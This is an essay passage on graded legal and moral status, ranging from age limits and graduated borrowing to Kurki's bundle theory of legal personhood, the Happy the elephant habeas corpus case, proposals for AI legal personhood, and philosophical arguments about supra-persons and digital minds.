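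However, the participants were judging the shopkeeper, not the customer. He knowingly broke the law, and Lane and colleagues' explanation is that people take this as a sign of bad character. In another experiment, participants also expected people who broke such limits to be less honest and trustworthy. Nobody asked them whether a person becomes wiser at 18, so the study doesn't show that the law changes people's views of teenagers' maturity.

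A sharp line may be useful because it is harder to evade than a graduated rule. Shopkeepers who would never sell alcohol to a 17-year-old because it is illegal might be less firm about a rule that allowed weaker drinks at 16 and stronger ones later. The economist David Friedman weighs himself every morning and allows himself no ice cream if he is over 160 pounds. He knows that a tenth of a pound makes no difference and that his scale isn't that accurate, but a more complicated rule would be easier to evade when he wanted ice cream.

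### Outcomes that divide and outcomes that don't

Money and time are the easiest outcomes to vary by degree, since a court can award any amount of damages and, within the limits legislators set, almost any length of sentence. Judges can use this freedom to reduce the effect of an all-or-nothing verdict. If a jury wrongly convicts a driver of murder when his crime was manslaughter of the most serious kind, a judge with enough discretion can sentence him to eleven years, only one more than the maximum for manslaughter. Tax law could also be more gradual. *Introduction*, which opens a 2021 journal issue on legal discontinuity, describes Eric Kades's proposal to replace the all-or-nothing rule for American donors with one that lets them deduct a fraction of a gift, depending on how charitable its purpose is.

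Spending limits are the most promising way to make the transition to legal adulthood gradual. For example, a 14-year-old could be allowed to borrow up to £200 on her own authority, with the limit doubling every six months.

| Age | Borrowing limit |
|---|---|
| 14 | £200 |
| 15 | £800 |
| 16 | £3,200 |
| 17 | £12,800 |
| 18 | £51,200, after which the limit ends |

A 17-year-old could borrow about £51,000 on the day before her eighteenth birthday. Few 18-year-olds would want to borrow more, so ending the limit the next day would change very little. A bank would need only her date of birth to work out her limit. Latey's committee rejected a gradual reduction in protection between 18 and 21 because it expected tradesmen to treat everyone in that age range alike. That is less of a concern here because a loan within the limit would be fully binding, so a lender would have no reason to refuse it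 because of her age. It is harder to decide whether any 16-year-old should be able to owe £3,200, but legislators could address that by changing the figures.

It is much harder to grade an outcome by how certain a court is of the facts. Friedman describes a system in which a defendant who would get four years if certainly guilty gets two if there is a 50% chance he is guilty. Half of the people given that reduced sentence would be innocent. He adds that juries may be unable to judge probabilities that precisely. The idea is more attractive for damages. A plaintiff with a 40% chance of being in the right about a £1 million claim now gets nothing, and one with a 60% chance gets everything. A proportional rule would give them £400,000 and £600,000, but it would make many defendants pay for harm they didn't cause.

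Criminal verdicts are also hard to grade because they determine whether the state may punish someone at all, and they change how other people treat that person. In *Discontinuities in Criminal Law*, Eisenberg accepts that punishment that varies gradually would be better in principle, but describes several obstacles. One is that even a very short prison sentence differs in kind from no prison. Another is that stigma doesn't shrink in proportion to the offence. An employer who rejects applicants with a criminal record may not ask whether the jury was barely convinced.

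Marriage is harder still to divide, because the spouses and everyone who deals with them need to know whether they are married. Otherwise the spouses could not tell whether they were free to marry anyone else. But a legislator could grade some of the consequences of marriage, for example by making each spouse's share of the family home grow with every year they stay together. Similarly, surgeons must either remove a young patient's appendix or leave it in, however competent she is to consent, but they can give her wishes more weight as she gets older.

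Votes are a hard case because they are easy to divide into fractions. A country could count a person's vote as a quarter of a vote at 15, half at 16, three-quarters at 17 and a full vote at 18. 400,000 voters aged 16 would then have as much influence as 200,000 adults. This might seem a fair compromise between those who think 16-year-olds are ready to vote and those who don't. It would not put anyone in a permanently lower class, since everyone would pass through the same stages.

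Fractional votes would create practical problems, such as keeping the ballot secret in a village where only two people have quarter votes. But the main objection is that a vote matters to the person who casts it beyond its effect on the result. One vote almost never decides a national election, so half a vote would give a 16-year-old almost no influence. She mostly gains recognition from voting, as a citizen whose opinion counts as much as anyone's. Half a vote explicitly denies her that, so she might reasonably prefer to wait two years for a full vote.

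Fractional votes would also make it harder to defend equal votes among adults. If a 16-year-old gets half a vote because she understands politics less well than most adults, one could ask why an adult who understands it no better gets a whole one. Under the present rule, a legislator can answer that adults vote as equals and that children are not yet adults. That answer is harder to give once the law accepts that a citizen's vote can count for less because she is less competent. A borrowing limit carries no such risk, since nobody thinks that people are equals only if they can all borrow the same amount.

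## Legal personhood as a divisible bundle

A borrowing limit restricts one of a legal person's powers and leaves the others intact. Legal personhood as a whole might be divisible in the same way. Lawyers have traditionally held instead that everything is either a person, which can hold rights or bear duties, or a thing, which can do neither.

The strict division between persons and things came from European scholars who wrote between the sixteenth and nineteenth centuries. Lawyers often credit it to Gaius, a Roman jurist who arranged his textbook under persons, things and actions. Kurki doubts that Gaius meant the division so strictly, because he discussed slaves under both persons and things.

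### Why two categories are not enough

On the traditional view, which beings count as persons depends on what it takes to hold a right, and legal philosophers disagree about that. According to the interest theory, someone has a right if another person's duty serves her interests. According to the will theory, she has a right only if she can control the duty, as a lender can by demanding repayment or cancelling the debt.

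Neither theory gives the results that lawyers expect. Under the interest theory, a law against cruelty gives a dog a right, which is enough to make it a legal person. In an earlier chapter, *Why Things Can Hold Rights*, Kurki points out that foetuses would also be legal persons wherever the law protects them from some forms of abortion. Under the will theory, a newborn has no rights and so isn't a legal person.

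In 2014, a New York court ruled that chimpanzees could not have the legal rights of human beings because they could not bear legal duties. But infants have no legal duties either, so this test excludes them as well.

Slavery is also hard to describe using only the categories of person and thing. In the United States before the Civil War, enslaved people were property and could not make enforceable contracts. But criminal law treated them partly as persons, since courts could convict them of crimes and they could appeal their convictions.

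### Kurki's bundle theory

In *A Theory of Legal Personhood* (2019), Kurki compares legal personhood to ownership. The owner of a house usually has several separate rights, such as the right to live in it, let it or sell it, but can lack one and still be the owner. Legal personhood is similarly a bundle of "incidents", and a legal person has most of them. Someone can hold a few without being a legal person, or be a legal person for limited purposes only.

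The table below applies Kurki's incidents to four cases. The first seven are passive, so holding them doesn't require the ability to act. The last two are active.

| Incident | Infant | Adult | Company | Pet dog in New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protection of life, liberty and body | Yes | Yes | Has no body to protect | Only from cruelty, neglect and unjustified killing |
| Benefiting from contracts or trusts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only from a trust for its care |
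| Owning property | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Being impossible to own | Yes | Yes | Doubtful, since people buy and sell its shares | No |
| Being a party to a lawsuit | Yes, through a representative | Yes | Yes | No |
| Having the legal status of a crime victim | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Having a claim to compensation for harm | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Making legal decisions | No | Yes | Yes, through its directors | No |
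| Being liable for wrongs | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The infant has only the passive incidents. The company has both active ones but lacks the protections that matter most to the infant, so calling either one more of a legal person than the other would be misleading.

Kurki distinguishes being a thing from not being a person. Whether a being is a thing depends on whether anyone can own it, so a being can be neither a person nor a thing. Medieval English courts could declare a man an outlaw, which stripped him of his rights but did not allow anyone to own him. A being can also be partly both, as enslaved people were.

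Kurki admits that his theory is more complicated than the traditional one and has no clear boundary. If having most of the incidents is enough for legal personhood, it is reasonable to ask how many count as most. The legal scholar Raffael Fasel suggests a tidier test, under which legal persons are those who hold fundamental rights. That test would exclude the dog and include the infant, but the dispute would then be over which rights are fundamental.

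The lack of a boundary does less harm in law than in a theory of moral status. A judge rarely has to count the incidents of personhood, because she can decide separately whether a dog can inherit money and whether its owner can sell it. The boundary matters mainly when a rule uses the word "person" without defining it.

### Happy the elephant

Habeas corpus is an old procedure that allows a detained person, or anyone acting for her, to make the captor justify the detention in court. In 2018 an American organisation, the Nonhuman Rights Project, sought habeas corpus for Happy, an Asian elephant who had lived at the Bronx Zoo for about forty years, to have her moved to a sanctuary. The zoo had followed every law on the care of elephants, and nobody seriously disputed that elephants are self-aware, have long memories and feel empathy.

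New York's highest court rejected the request by five votes to two in June 2022 (Russell and Mann, 2022, *New York Court of Appeals Roundup*). Chief Judge DiFiore (2022), in *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Breheny*, wrote for the majority that habeas corpus protects human beings because they are human, and that an animal's intelligence or autonomy makes no difference. She also connected legal personhood with the ability to bear duties, which animals lack individually and as a group. Companies do bear duties, and human beings act through them, but a company cannot use habeas corpus because it cannot be imprisoned.

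DiFiore also objected that habeas corpus is for people who are entitled to immediate release. Happy could not walk free in New York, so a court could at most move her from one lawful confinement to another. DiFiore further argued that if an elephant could challenge its confinement, someone would soon ask the same for dogs, pigs and chickens, many of which live in much tighter spaces. Farmers, pet owners and medical researchers would then have to defend themselves in court, and judges would have no clear standard for deciding which species qualified.

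Judge Rowan Wilson answered most of this in a long dissent. He thought the majority had confused those who can create rights with those who can hold them. Elephants can't give anyone rights, but people can give rights to elephants, just as they do to young children and to profoundly disabled adults who will never bear a duty. The fact that these people are human doesn't answer his point. If duties matter because rights come from a social contract, some members of a species can't agree to that contract for the others.

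Wilson also relied on the history of habeas corpus. In 1772 an English judge used it to free James Sommersett, an enslaved man whose captors had put him on a ship bound for Jamaica. In 1860 the same New York court that later heard Happy's case upheld the release of eight enslaved people whose owner was taking them from Virginia to Texas. American law treated such people as property, but that had not prevented them from using the procedure. Judges had also used it to move children from one guardian to another, which is closer than immediate release to what Happy's lawyers wanted.

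E&E News' *Happy the elephant loses legal bid for human rights* quotes a second dissent, in which Judge Jenny Rivera called Happy's captivity "an affront to a civilized society".

Wilson is more convincing about duties, since the majority's test would exclude infants unless one already assumes that being human is what counts. The majority is more convincing about the lack of a standard. Wilson would have judges weigh the value of freedom to the animal against the value of her captivity to the zoo and to society. That might work for one elephant, but it is hard to see how it would settle the case of a pig on a law-abiding farm. This is a good reason to leave the matter to legislators, but not to conclude that an elephant can't have a right.

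The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. DiFiore accepts that New York law doesn't treat animals as mere things, and Wilson thinks it is irrelevant whether Happy is a "person". In Kurki's terms, they disagree about whether an elephant should have one incident of legal personhood, the ability to challenge her confinement through a representative.

The Nonhuman Rights Project called the dissents a "tremendous victory", but they have not yet changed the outcome of any such case in New York. In December 2022 the New York Court of Appeals refused to hear Happy's case again (*Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc., etc. v James J. Breheny, etc*, 2022). In January 2025 the Colorado Supreme Court also ruled against the organisation, holding that five elephants at a Colorado Springs zoo were not persons who could use habeas corpus.

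Sebo argues in *Insects, AI Systems, and the Future of Legal Personhood* that many insects and some future AI systems should have at least minimal legal protection for their own sakes, because there is a realistic chance that they can be harmed. Sebo accepts that this would be an enormous expansion, since there are about 120 million insects for every human being. Sebo calls them legal persons only on the assumption that nothing else can have such protection. That assumption is false if the bundle can be divided. For example, a legislature could forbid farmers to kill crickets painfully without letting anyone sue in a cricket's name.

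### Leshem's epipersons

Leshem (2026) argues in *Law's Shifting Circles* (*Georgetown Law Journal*) that American legislators and judges have long treated many things that aren't persons as deserving protection, so lawyers who want to protect such things have precedents to build on. She objects to the familiar story in which the law once protected only a few human beings and has steadily admitted more, because it leaves these protections out. Campaigners for animals, rivers, foetuses and AI systems all tell this story, and each group expects its own cause to be next.

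Leshem argues that the law gave the highest moral status to God, the country and human beings, which she calls "superpersons". Some of their dignity passed to objects connected with them. A religious relic had dignity because of God, a flag because of the nation, and a corpse because of the human being who had died. She calls such objects "epipersons" when the law treated them as something like persons themselves. Courts would enforce their dignity interests, and owners were not free to treat them as they liked, but they did not have the full rights of human beings.

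Leshem draws her evidence from several centuries of statutes, court decisions and advocates' arguments. She cites laws against abusing corpses, desecrating flags and damaging sacred sites, and limits on what owners may do with venerated objects. Some of these protections have weakened. For example, as people worried more about separating church and state, the law gave less weight to God's dignity, though it also began to recognise the gods of other religions. Leshem concludes that the law has several circles of concern, which can shrink as well as grow.

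She suggests that embryos, lakes and AI systems without feelings could all have the same status, between that of a person and that of ordinary property.

It is debatable how much the historical evidence supports this. A law against mutilating corpses might exist for the sake of the corpse, the grieving relatives, or the person who died and cared what would happen to her body. If it is a crime to mutilate even the body of a man who had no family and no wishes about his burial, then neither grief nor the wishes of the dead can be the whole explanation. But the law might still protect the living by upholding public decency. Leshem looks at what lawmakers said as well as what they enacted, which helps, though lawmakers may speak of a corpse's dignity when their concern is for the living.

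Kurki would be more sceptical about lakes. He thinks that legal personhood makes sense only for something that has interests, meaning that things can go well or badly for it. If a legislature declared a sip of coffee to be a legal person, it would be hard to say what the declaration meant. Similarly, a law that calls a river a legal person may be valid and still be best understood as giving powers to the people who look after the river. Leshem's middle category partly avoids this objection, because the law can limit an owner's powers over a lake whether or not the lake has interests, although someone must still be able to go to court when the owner ignores those limits.

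### Dividing the bundle for AI systems

In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) divide the bundle further than Kurki does. They think communities create personhood to solve problems, so people should decide an AI system's legal position by asking which rights and responsibilities would be useful to give it, not by first asking what it really is. For example, an AI system might be able to make contracts and pay damages but not vote.

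Leibo and colleagues' main example is an AI system that earns enough money to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then harms someone, there may be nobody to sue. They compare it to a ship, which can do serious damage while its owner is abroad or hidden behind a chain of companies. Maritime law therefore lets the injured party sue the ship itself. If the owner doesn't appear, a court can order the ship sold and use the money to pay the claim. Courts could likewise seize an ownerless AI system's funds or order its software shut down.

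The ship has duties but needs no rights. Their other example, the Whanganui River in New Zealand, is closer to having rights without duties. The river became a legal person in 2017, after local Māori had campaigned for more than a century. They regard it as an ancestor that has already done its part by sustaining them and is owed care in return. Leibo and colleagues imagine a family that feels the same way about an AI system trained on a dead grandmother's diaries and messages.

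Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths*, agrees that most legal systems could make an AI system a legal person, but he thinks none has to and, for now, none should. One reason to grant personhood would be that an AI system deserved it, but he doesn't think any does yet. The other would be convenience, to which he objects that personhood could make it harder to hold anyone responsible. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making advanced robots "electronic persons" who would pay for the damage they caused. If a self-driving car were such a person, its manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to sue the car, which would have no assets to pay damages.

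Suppose a delivery robot causes £100,000 of harm and has £5,000 in its account. If the robot is liable instead of its manufacturer, the victim loses £95,000. If she can sue both, she loses nothing, and the robot's £5,000 might help if the manufacturer goes bankrupt. Chesterman's objection is therefore decisive against making the robot liable *instead of* a human or company, but much weaker against making it liable as well.

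Leibo and colleagues are interested in the case where no one else is left to sue. But if the law made special arrangements for ownerless systems, a company might try to leave its riskiest systems without an owner. Chesterman would deal with the problem earlier, by making developers keep their systems traceable and set money aside for any harm they cause. That money could still compensate a victim after the owner had died. A court would also need the power to seize a system's funds and shut it down, but this requires only one or two incidents of personhood, which a ship already has even though it is someone's property.

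Chesterman also rejects the comparison with companies, because a company consists of humans who make its decisions, whereas an AI system is made by humans. In *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, Brensing (2026) tries to avoid this difficulty by putting AI systems inside companies. Each system would run a company with a fixed purpose, and a second, human-controlled company would own the first and remain liable for it. This is fairly close to Chesterman's own position, since he allows that people could set up companies for AI systems as long as any limit on liability was clear to those who dealt with them.

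### Laws that deny AI systems personhood

Several American states have already denied legal personhood to AI systems. In 2023 North Dakota's legislators voted almost unanimously to define "person" so that it excludes AI, animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment. Leshem lists laws in Idaho and Utah that also deny personhood to AI systems and other nonhumans, and a narrower law in Tennessee that focuses on AI. Legislators in Alaska, California, Missouri, Ohio, Oklahoma, South Carolina and Washington have introduced similar bills. The Ohio bill would also forbid anyone to consider an AI system conscious, though a legislature can decide what legal rights a system has but not whether it feels anything.

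Elsewhere the question has come up for one incident of legal personhood at a time. Brensing describes attempts to have an AI system called DABUS recognised as an inventor. Authorities in Australia, the United Kingdom, the United States, the European Union and Switzerland all refused, because only a human being can be an inventor under their patent laws.

It isn't clear how much the state laws prevent. If any right makes its holder a person, a North Dakota law that gave an AI system a single protection would contradict the state's own definition. On Kurki's theory, the law would not contradict it, just as the state can punish cruelty to a horse without making the horse a person. The laws may also have little effect on companies that AI systems run. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern argues that American law might permit a company with no human members, and such a company would be a legal person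 because it was a company. Critics reply that people could use such companies to escape responsibility, which seems a more urgent problem for legislators than the definition of "person".

### Partial status and subordination

The main worry about dividing legal personhood is that lawmakers have previously divided it in ways that oppressed people. Slavery left people with the burdens of personhood but took away nearly all of its protections, so that a man could be hanged for a crime and also sold to pay his owner's debt. Under the English and American doctrine of coverture, a married woman's legal existence largely merged with her husband's. Her property became his, and he could lawfully beat her as "chastisement". In both cases, people with full legal personhood decided which rights and duties the others would have, and did so to their own advantage.

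Comparisons between people and animals also have an ugly history. Wilson begins his dissent with Ota Benga, a Mbuti man whom the Bronx Zoo exhibited in its monkey house in 1906. DiFiore calls it "an odious comparison" to treat an elephant's case as the next step after the cases of enslaved people and abused women and children.

This history is a serious objection to letting usefulness alone decide who gets which incidents, as Leibo and colleagues seem to recommend. Slavery was very useful to slaveholders. Chesterman notes that some writers have even proposed, as a model for AI, a Roman rule that let a slave manage and trade with a fund of money although he was not a legal person. The rule was an ingenious way to limit liability, but it also shows how easily lawyers can give someone just enough legal personhood to make him profitable.

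The usual reply is that slavery and coverture took incidents away from people who should have had all of them, whereas an intermediate status for elephants would add protection for beings who now have very little. Creating that status need not lower any human's, and a legislature could guarantee that it doesn't by giving every human being the full set of passive incidents from birth, as the *Civil Code of Québec* largely does already, and using intermediate categories only for nonhumans.

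That guarantee answers the fear that disabled people or children would end up in the middle category. But the new protections would still restrict others. Wilson himself points out that a right for Happy also limits what the zoo may do. A farmer would lose some of his power over his pigs. The loss of such a power isn't always a good reason to object, since slaveholders lost all of theirs over the people they had enslaved, but sometimes it is. A 2025 North Dakota bill would have treated an embryo as a person from fertilisation and allowed courts to punish women who sought abortions. Protecting an embryo restricts what a woman may do with her own body, which is a much more serious loss than a zoo's loss of an exhibit.

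The reply also leaves out the danger that an intermediate status will become permanent. If chimpanzees turned out to deserve the full protection that infants have, granting them a modest set of rights might make it easier for people to stop there. However, having no rights in the meantime wouldn't make chimpanzees better off. The court decisions on Sommersett and the eight people in New York left most enslaved people in slavery, but they freed those nine and gave opponents of slavery a precedent to cite.

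## Moral status above the human level

Giving elephants or chimpanzees an intermediate status would still leave humans at the top. But if people rank above dogs because they are more self-aware and reason better, a being that far surpasses people in these abilities, such as an enhanced human, an AI system or a visitor from another planet, might rank above people. Anyone who thinks a person's pain matters more than an equal pain in a mouse seems to have just as much reason to think this being's pain would matter more than ours.

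Philosophers use the terms "post-person" and "supra-person" for a being that has a higher moral status than a person, not just greater abilities. They disagree about whether such a being could exist.

### More powers without more status

In *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009), Allen Buchanan doubts that any being could have a higher moral status than a person. He accepts that enhancement can raise a being's status to that of a person. To use an example from Agar's *Why is it possible to enhance moral status and why doing so is wrong?* (2013), a sheep whose implants gave it the mental powers of a human person would gain a person's moral protections. But Buchanan thinks improving the reasoning of someone who is already a person would presumably produce "an enhanced person, not a new kind of being".

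His reason is that personhood is a threshold. On his account, which follows Kant, persons are beings who can reason about what to do and hold one another accountable. Other people owe a person reasons for how they treat her and may not simply manage her as they would a sheep. They owe her cleverer neighbour the same, but it is hard to say what further kind of respect he could be due for being cleverer.

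Human equality seems to support Buchanan's view. In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, Schwitzgebel considers whether a being might have higher moral status than us by having much more of something that already matters. Depending on the moral theory, this could be the capacity for pleasure and pain, for reasoning, or for flourishing in friendship, work and play. The simplest version of this idea would also rank some humans above others, which is Kagan's problem of normal variation.

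Some people feel much more joy and suffering in an ordinary week than others do, but few would say they deserve more moral consideration. If we defend human equality by denying that having more of a capacity gives someone a higher moral status, we can't then rank superhumans above us just because they have more of that capacity.

Schwitzgebel sees two ways to avoid this problem. A being might have so much more of the capacity that it differs from us in kind. Or it might have the same status as we do but deserve more in practice because it has more to gain or lose.

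### A second threshold

The first way round requires a threshold above the one for persons. Agar borrows Douglas's distinction between strong and weak thresholds. No improvement in a capacity above a strong threshold changes moral status, while above a weak threshold moderate improvements make no difference but much larger ones could.

Agar compares weak thresholds to a language school that uses a test to place students in introductory, intermediate or advanced Spanish. Some students in the intermediate class speak much better than others, but they are all equally members of it, and there can still be a class above.

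The invented scale puts a dolphin at 4, the threshold for persons at 5 and an adult at 10. Suppose that all human persons fall between 5 and 15 and that a second threshold lies at 30. They would all have equal status, just as they would if 5 were the only threshold. Their equality is therefore no evidence against a second threshold. It rules out only the view that *every* increase in the capacity raises status.

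The variations and arbitrariness objections apply to the second threshold as well as the first, and enhancement would make them urgent. If a clinic could raise a person's capacity by one point a year, a woman who started at 10 would reach 30 after twenty years. She would then have a higher moral status than her twin sister, who stopped a year earlier at 29.

How much the sister loses depends on how much moral status differs across the line. According to *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status*, beings just either side of a line can differ only moderately in status, so she would lose little. Agar expects a large difference. He points out that an intermediate Spanish class is very different from an introductory one, even if the best beginner is almost as good as the weakest intermediate student. But the classes differ because a school has to teach one lesson to a whole room, and there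 is no comparable reason to give the twins such different moral status.

### More inviolable than a person

Buchanan also thinks persons are inviolable, meaning others may not sacrifice them for a greater benefit to someone else. If that protection is already complete, a higher status could not strengthen it.

McMahan replies that hardly anyone believes inviolability is complete. Most people would accept killing one innocent person if nothing else could prevent the murder of a very large number of others. He also argues that absolute prohibitions are arbitrary. If torture is absolutely forbidden, then the mildest act that counts as torture is wrong even to prevent a catastrophe, while a very slightly milder act that doesn't count might be permissible. He says people really believe that everyone is violable to some degree, and ordinary adults to a very low degree.

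This leaves room for beings who are even less violable. McMahan imagines supra-persons whose psychological capacities exceed ours by more than ours exceed those of any animal. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that killing one innocent person is justified only if it saves about 1,000 other innocent people. Killing a person might then be permissible to save only 900 or 950 supra-persons, while killing one supra-person might require saving 1,100 or even 2,000 ordinary people.

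These figures are surprisingly modest. If we have as much reason to save 900 supra-persons as to save 1,000 people, each supra-person counts for only about 11% more than a person. Yet most people would kill a chimpanzee to save a human life, and supra-persons are assumed to exceed us in capacity by more than we exceed chimpanzees.

It is also unclear whether the example is about status. McMahan stipulates that supra-persons live much longer than we do and are capable of much greater well-being, so each of them loses more by dying. Someone who thinks all sentient beings have the same status could therefore agree that fewer supra-persons would be enough. To isolate status, we would have to imagine supra-persons who live no longer than we do and are no happier, and the case for counting them more heavily is then much less intuitive.

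### A capacity that we lack

McMahan suspects Buchanan is right that merely improving our existing capacities would not raise our moral status. On the usual view, we rank above animals because we have something they lack altogether. But self-consciousness and the ability to act for reasons seem to have emerged as evolution improved several simpler capacities at once. Enhancing our capacities might likewise produce a new one.

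Schwitzgebel's second route to a higher status is through a capacity that humans can't conceive of, which he calls Z. There may be such capacities, just as there are things, like cryptocurrency, that a sea turtle will never understand. Turtles can feel pain but can't follow moral norms, humans can do both, and a third kind of being might have Z as well. A philosopher who thinks only one capacity matters, such as the capacity for pleasure and pain, can dismiss Z. But those who think several capacities matter have no clear reason to believe that humans have them all.

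McMahan suggests two candidates for such a capacity. The first is a kind of free will that is incompatible with determinism. Many people have thought that we have it, that animals don't, and that this explains our higher status. If they are right about its importance but wrong that we have it, a supra-person who did have it would be above us. But they would also lose their reason for ranking us above animals, so we would move down to the animals' level.

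The second candidate is the ability to experience other individuals' mental states directly while reflecting on them from one's own point of view. Many philosophers connect moral status with the ability to act morally, and this capacity would help with that more than ordinary empathy does. A supra-person who could feel both sides' anger in a quarrel might settle it very well. That seems to be a reason to make her a judge, but it is not obvious why her headache should matter more than a headache of someone in the quarrel.

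Agar would not be surprised that these candidates are disappointing. Buchanan warns against confusing "a failure of imagination with conceptual incoherence", but he finds higher statuses unconvincing without an account of what they would require. Agar answers that if a higher status requires a cognitive capacity we lack, we should expect to be unable to describe it properly. Someone who really understands Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a result about the limits of mathematical proof, can work through the main steps of its proof. Similarly, anyone who really understood a post-person's way of reasoning could do some of it, if slowly and with mistakes, and so would already be a post-person.

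That explains why we might have no description of a higher status if there is one. To show that there probably is one, Agar gives an inductive argument. Many philosophers recognise at least three levels, which he identifies as follows:

- rocks, which have a moral status of zero
- sentient beings that are not persons, such as sheep
- persons

Human abilities take up only a small part of the possible range, since there seems to be no limit to how well a being could reason. He argues that if the part we know contains three levels, the rest probably contains more. He compares this to inferring that intelligent life exists elsewhere because it exists on Earth, and thinks his argument is stronger because it starts from three cases instead of one.

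The German rules on contracts, which also have three levels, suggest why there may be no moral status above the human level. An adult already has the full power to contract, so the many decades people live after 18 are no reason to expect a fourth level. Moral status may stop in the same way if it depends on being able to take part in some practice, such as giving and answering reasons, but it has no obvious stopping point if it measures how valuable a being is. Counting the levels we already recognise can't show which of these accounts is right.

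Agar adds that we should defer to the sincere opinions of beings who reason much better than we do, as a moderately good mathematics student defers to a better one. He finds it absurd that 0.999 recurring equals 1, but believes it because better mathematicians do. However, mathematicians have nothing to gain from that equation. McMahan says the view that nobody could outrank us looks "suspiciously like a product of self-interest". One could suspect the same of superior beings who concluded that they outranked us, even if they were as sincere as people usually are when they rank themselves above sheep.

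### Gaining more and counting more

Schwitzgebel's other way of getting around human equality doesn't require a higher moral status. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) distinguish two kinds of being that might have stronger claims than ours. A super-beneficiary is "superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources", so it could have a stronger claim to them without having a higher status. A super-patient has a superhuman moral status, so its interests count for more than our equally strong interests.

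Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom think that super-patients, beings with a higher moral status than humans, are controversial, but that almost any popular theory of well-being allows for super-beneficiaries, beings that derive far more well-being from resources than humans do. Their examples are digital minds, which would run on computers and which they assume could be conscious. Such a mind might need far less energy than a human body and might think so fast that it experienced thousands of years in a single calendar year.

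A digital mind might also enjoy greater pleasures than a human can. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, whereas no single meal could improve them nearly as much. Evolution may therefore have made our worst pains more intense than our best pleasures. Designers could make a digital mind's pleasures as intense as our worst pains. If well-being consists instead in getting what one wants, they could make a mind that wanted only for someone to press a particular red button at least once.

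The last example is also the least persuasive. It is hard to believe that pressing the button would make that mind's life go wonderfully well, and some theories of well-being exclude such preferences as unreasonable. The examples of speed and pleasure don't depend on that theory.

### Dividing 100 units

The two kinds of being have different claims to resources. Suppose there are 100 units of resources, and a human's well-being is the square root of the number of units she receives. Her well-being is 3 if she receives 9 units and 10 if she receives all 100, so each extra unit helps her less than the one before.

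A super-beneficiary gets three times as much well-being as the human does from the same number of units, but its well-being has the same weight as hers. A super-patient gets as much well-being as the human does from the same number of units, but its well-being counts three times as much. The table shows how three rules would divide the 100 units between the human and each of these beings.

| Rule | Human and super-beneficiary | Human and super-patient |
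|---|---|---|
| Produce the greatest weighted total of well-being | 10 and 90 | 10 and 90 |
| Give each well-being in proportion to its status | 90 and 10 | 10 and 90 |
| Give each resources in proportion to its status | 50 and 50 | 25 and 75 |

Under the first rule, it makes no difference which kind of being the human has to share with, because multiplying the being's well-being by three has the same effect on the total whether the three represents efficiency or status. A utilitarian deciding how to divide the resources therefore has little need to settle whether there could be a status above ours.

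Under the second rule, the super-beneficiary and the super-patient receive very different shares. The human and the super-beneficiary have equal status, so they should be equally well off. The super-beneficiary's efficiency reduces its share, because it needs only 10 units to reach the level the human reaches with 90. The super-patient should be three times as well off as the human, which takes 90 units. An egalitarian therefore has less reason to fear super-beneficiaries than a utilitarian does, but at least as much reason to fear super-patients.

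Shulman and Bostrom warn that even people who aren't utilitarians could end up diverting resources from humans to digital minds. Governments already give aid to those who need it or would benefit from it, and a country that did the same for digital minds might have much less left for its human citizens.

"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" proposes a compromise in which super-beneficiaries receive 99.99% of all resources and humans receive 0.01%. For a utilitarian, this is about 99.99% as good as giving the super-beneficiaries everything. The paper suggests it might be more than 90% as good for humans as having everything themselves, because digital minds would create astronomical wealth.

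The compromise suits humans only if their well-being almost stops rising once they are very rich. Great wealth alone is not enough, because under the square-root rule a 0.01% share gives humans 1% of the well-being they would get from the whole, however large the total is. It is quite plausible that well-being levels off in this way when one person spends more on comforts, but less so when people would use the extra resources to have many more descendants.

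### Could a human be sacrificed?

Dying for someone else's benefit is a greater sacrifice than receiving a smaller share. Suppose a human would lose 400 units of well-being in a fatal medical experiment, the same amount the human in the earlier comparison with a dog would lose by dying. If the experiment would give a super-beneficiary 500 units, a consequentialist who wants the greatest total well-being should approve of it. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined "utility monsters" of this kind as an objection to utilitarianism.

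Now suppose the experiment would give a super-patient only 150 units. Since its well-being counts three times as much, these have a weight of 450, so a consequentialist who accepts differences in status should approve again. This result is harder to accept, because the sacrifice now leaves 250 fewer units of well-being in the world, whereas in the first case it left more.

Rights theorists think that persons have rights that others may not violate just to produce a better result, so they would reject sacrificing the human in the first experiment. The super-beneficiary's greater happiness doesn't give it a right to the human's life, just as a cheerful patient has no right to a gloomy patient's kidneys. The second experiment is harder because the answer depends on why humans have such rights.

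Agar approaches this by comparing supreme emergencies with supreme opportunities. In an emergency, it may be permissible to sacrifice a few people to prevent a disaster, such as some workers at a nuclear plant whose deaths would save a town. But people may not kill someone in a medical experiment merely because the knowledge would be very useful. He considers two explanations of this second rule:

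- Persons have a protective feature, such as the capacity for practical reason. They would still have it if post-persons existed, so the rule would still protect them.
- Persons have the highest status of anyone involved. If post-persons existed, this would no longer be true, so post-persons might be entitled to experiment on us as we experiment on monkeys.

Agar prefers the second explanation because it fits a pattern in which lower moral status seems to permit sacrifice for the benefit of those with higher status. For example, people feed carrots to rabbits and use monkeys to find treatments for human diseases.

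But people also sacrifice animals to benefit others of the same kind. A farmer may kill one infected sheep to protect the flock, and vets may test a sheep vaccine on sheep. The sheep that benefit don't have a higher status than the one sacrificed, so if the sacrifice is permissible, it must be because sheep lack whatever protects persons, which is the first explanation. Agar's pattern also describes only what people do to animals, and philosophers like Singer think much of it is wrong.

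A rights theorist can therefore hold that a human's right not to be killed would survive the arrival of post-persons. Humans might still be worse off in emergencies. *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* (2021) describes a runaway trolley that will kill one human unless someone diverts it towards five sheep. Most people would divert it. Post-humans who thought of us as we think of sheep might divert a trolley towards five humans to save one post-human.

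The same chapter argues that uncertainty would favour post-humans too. Suppose a human and a post-human are drowning, and a rescuer can save only one. The post-human's moral status may be higher than the human's or equal to it. Saving the human might be wrong, but saving the post-human can't be, so the rescuer should save the post-human.

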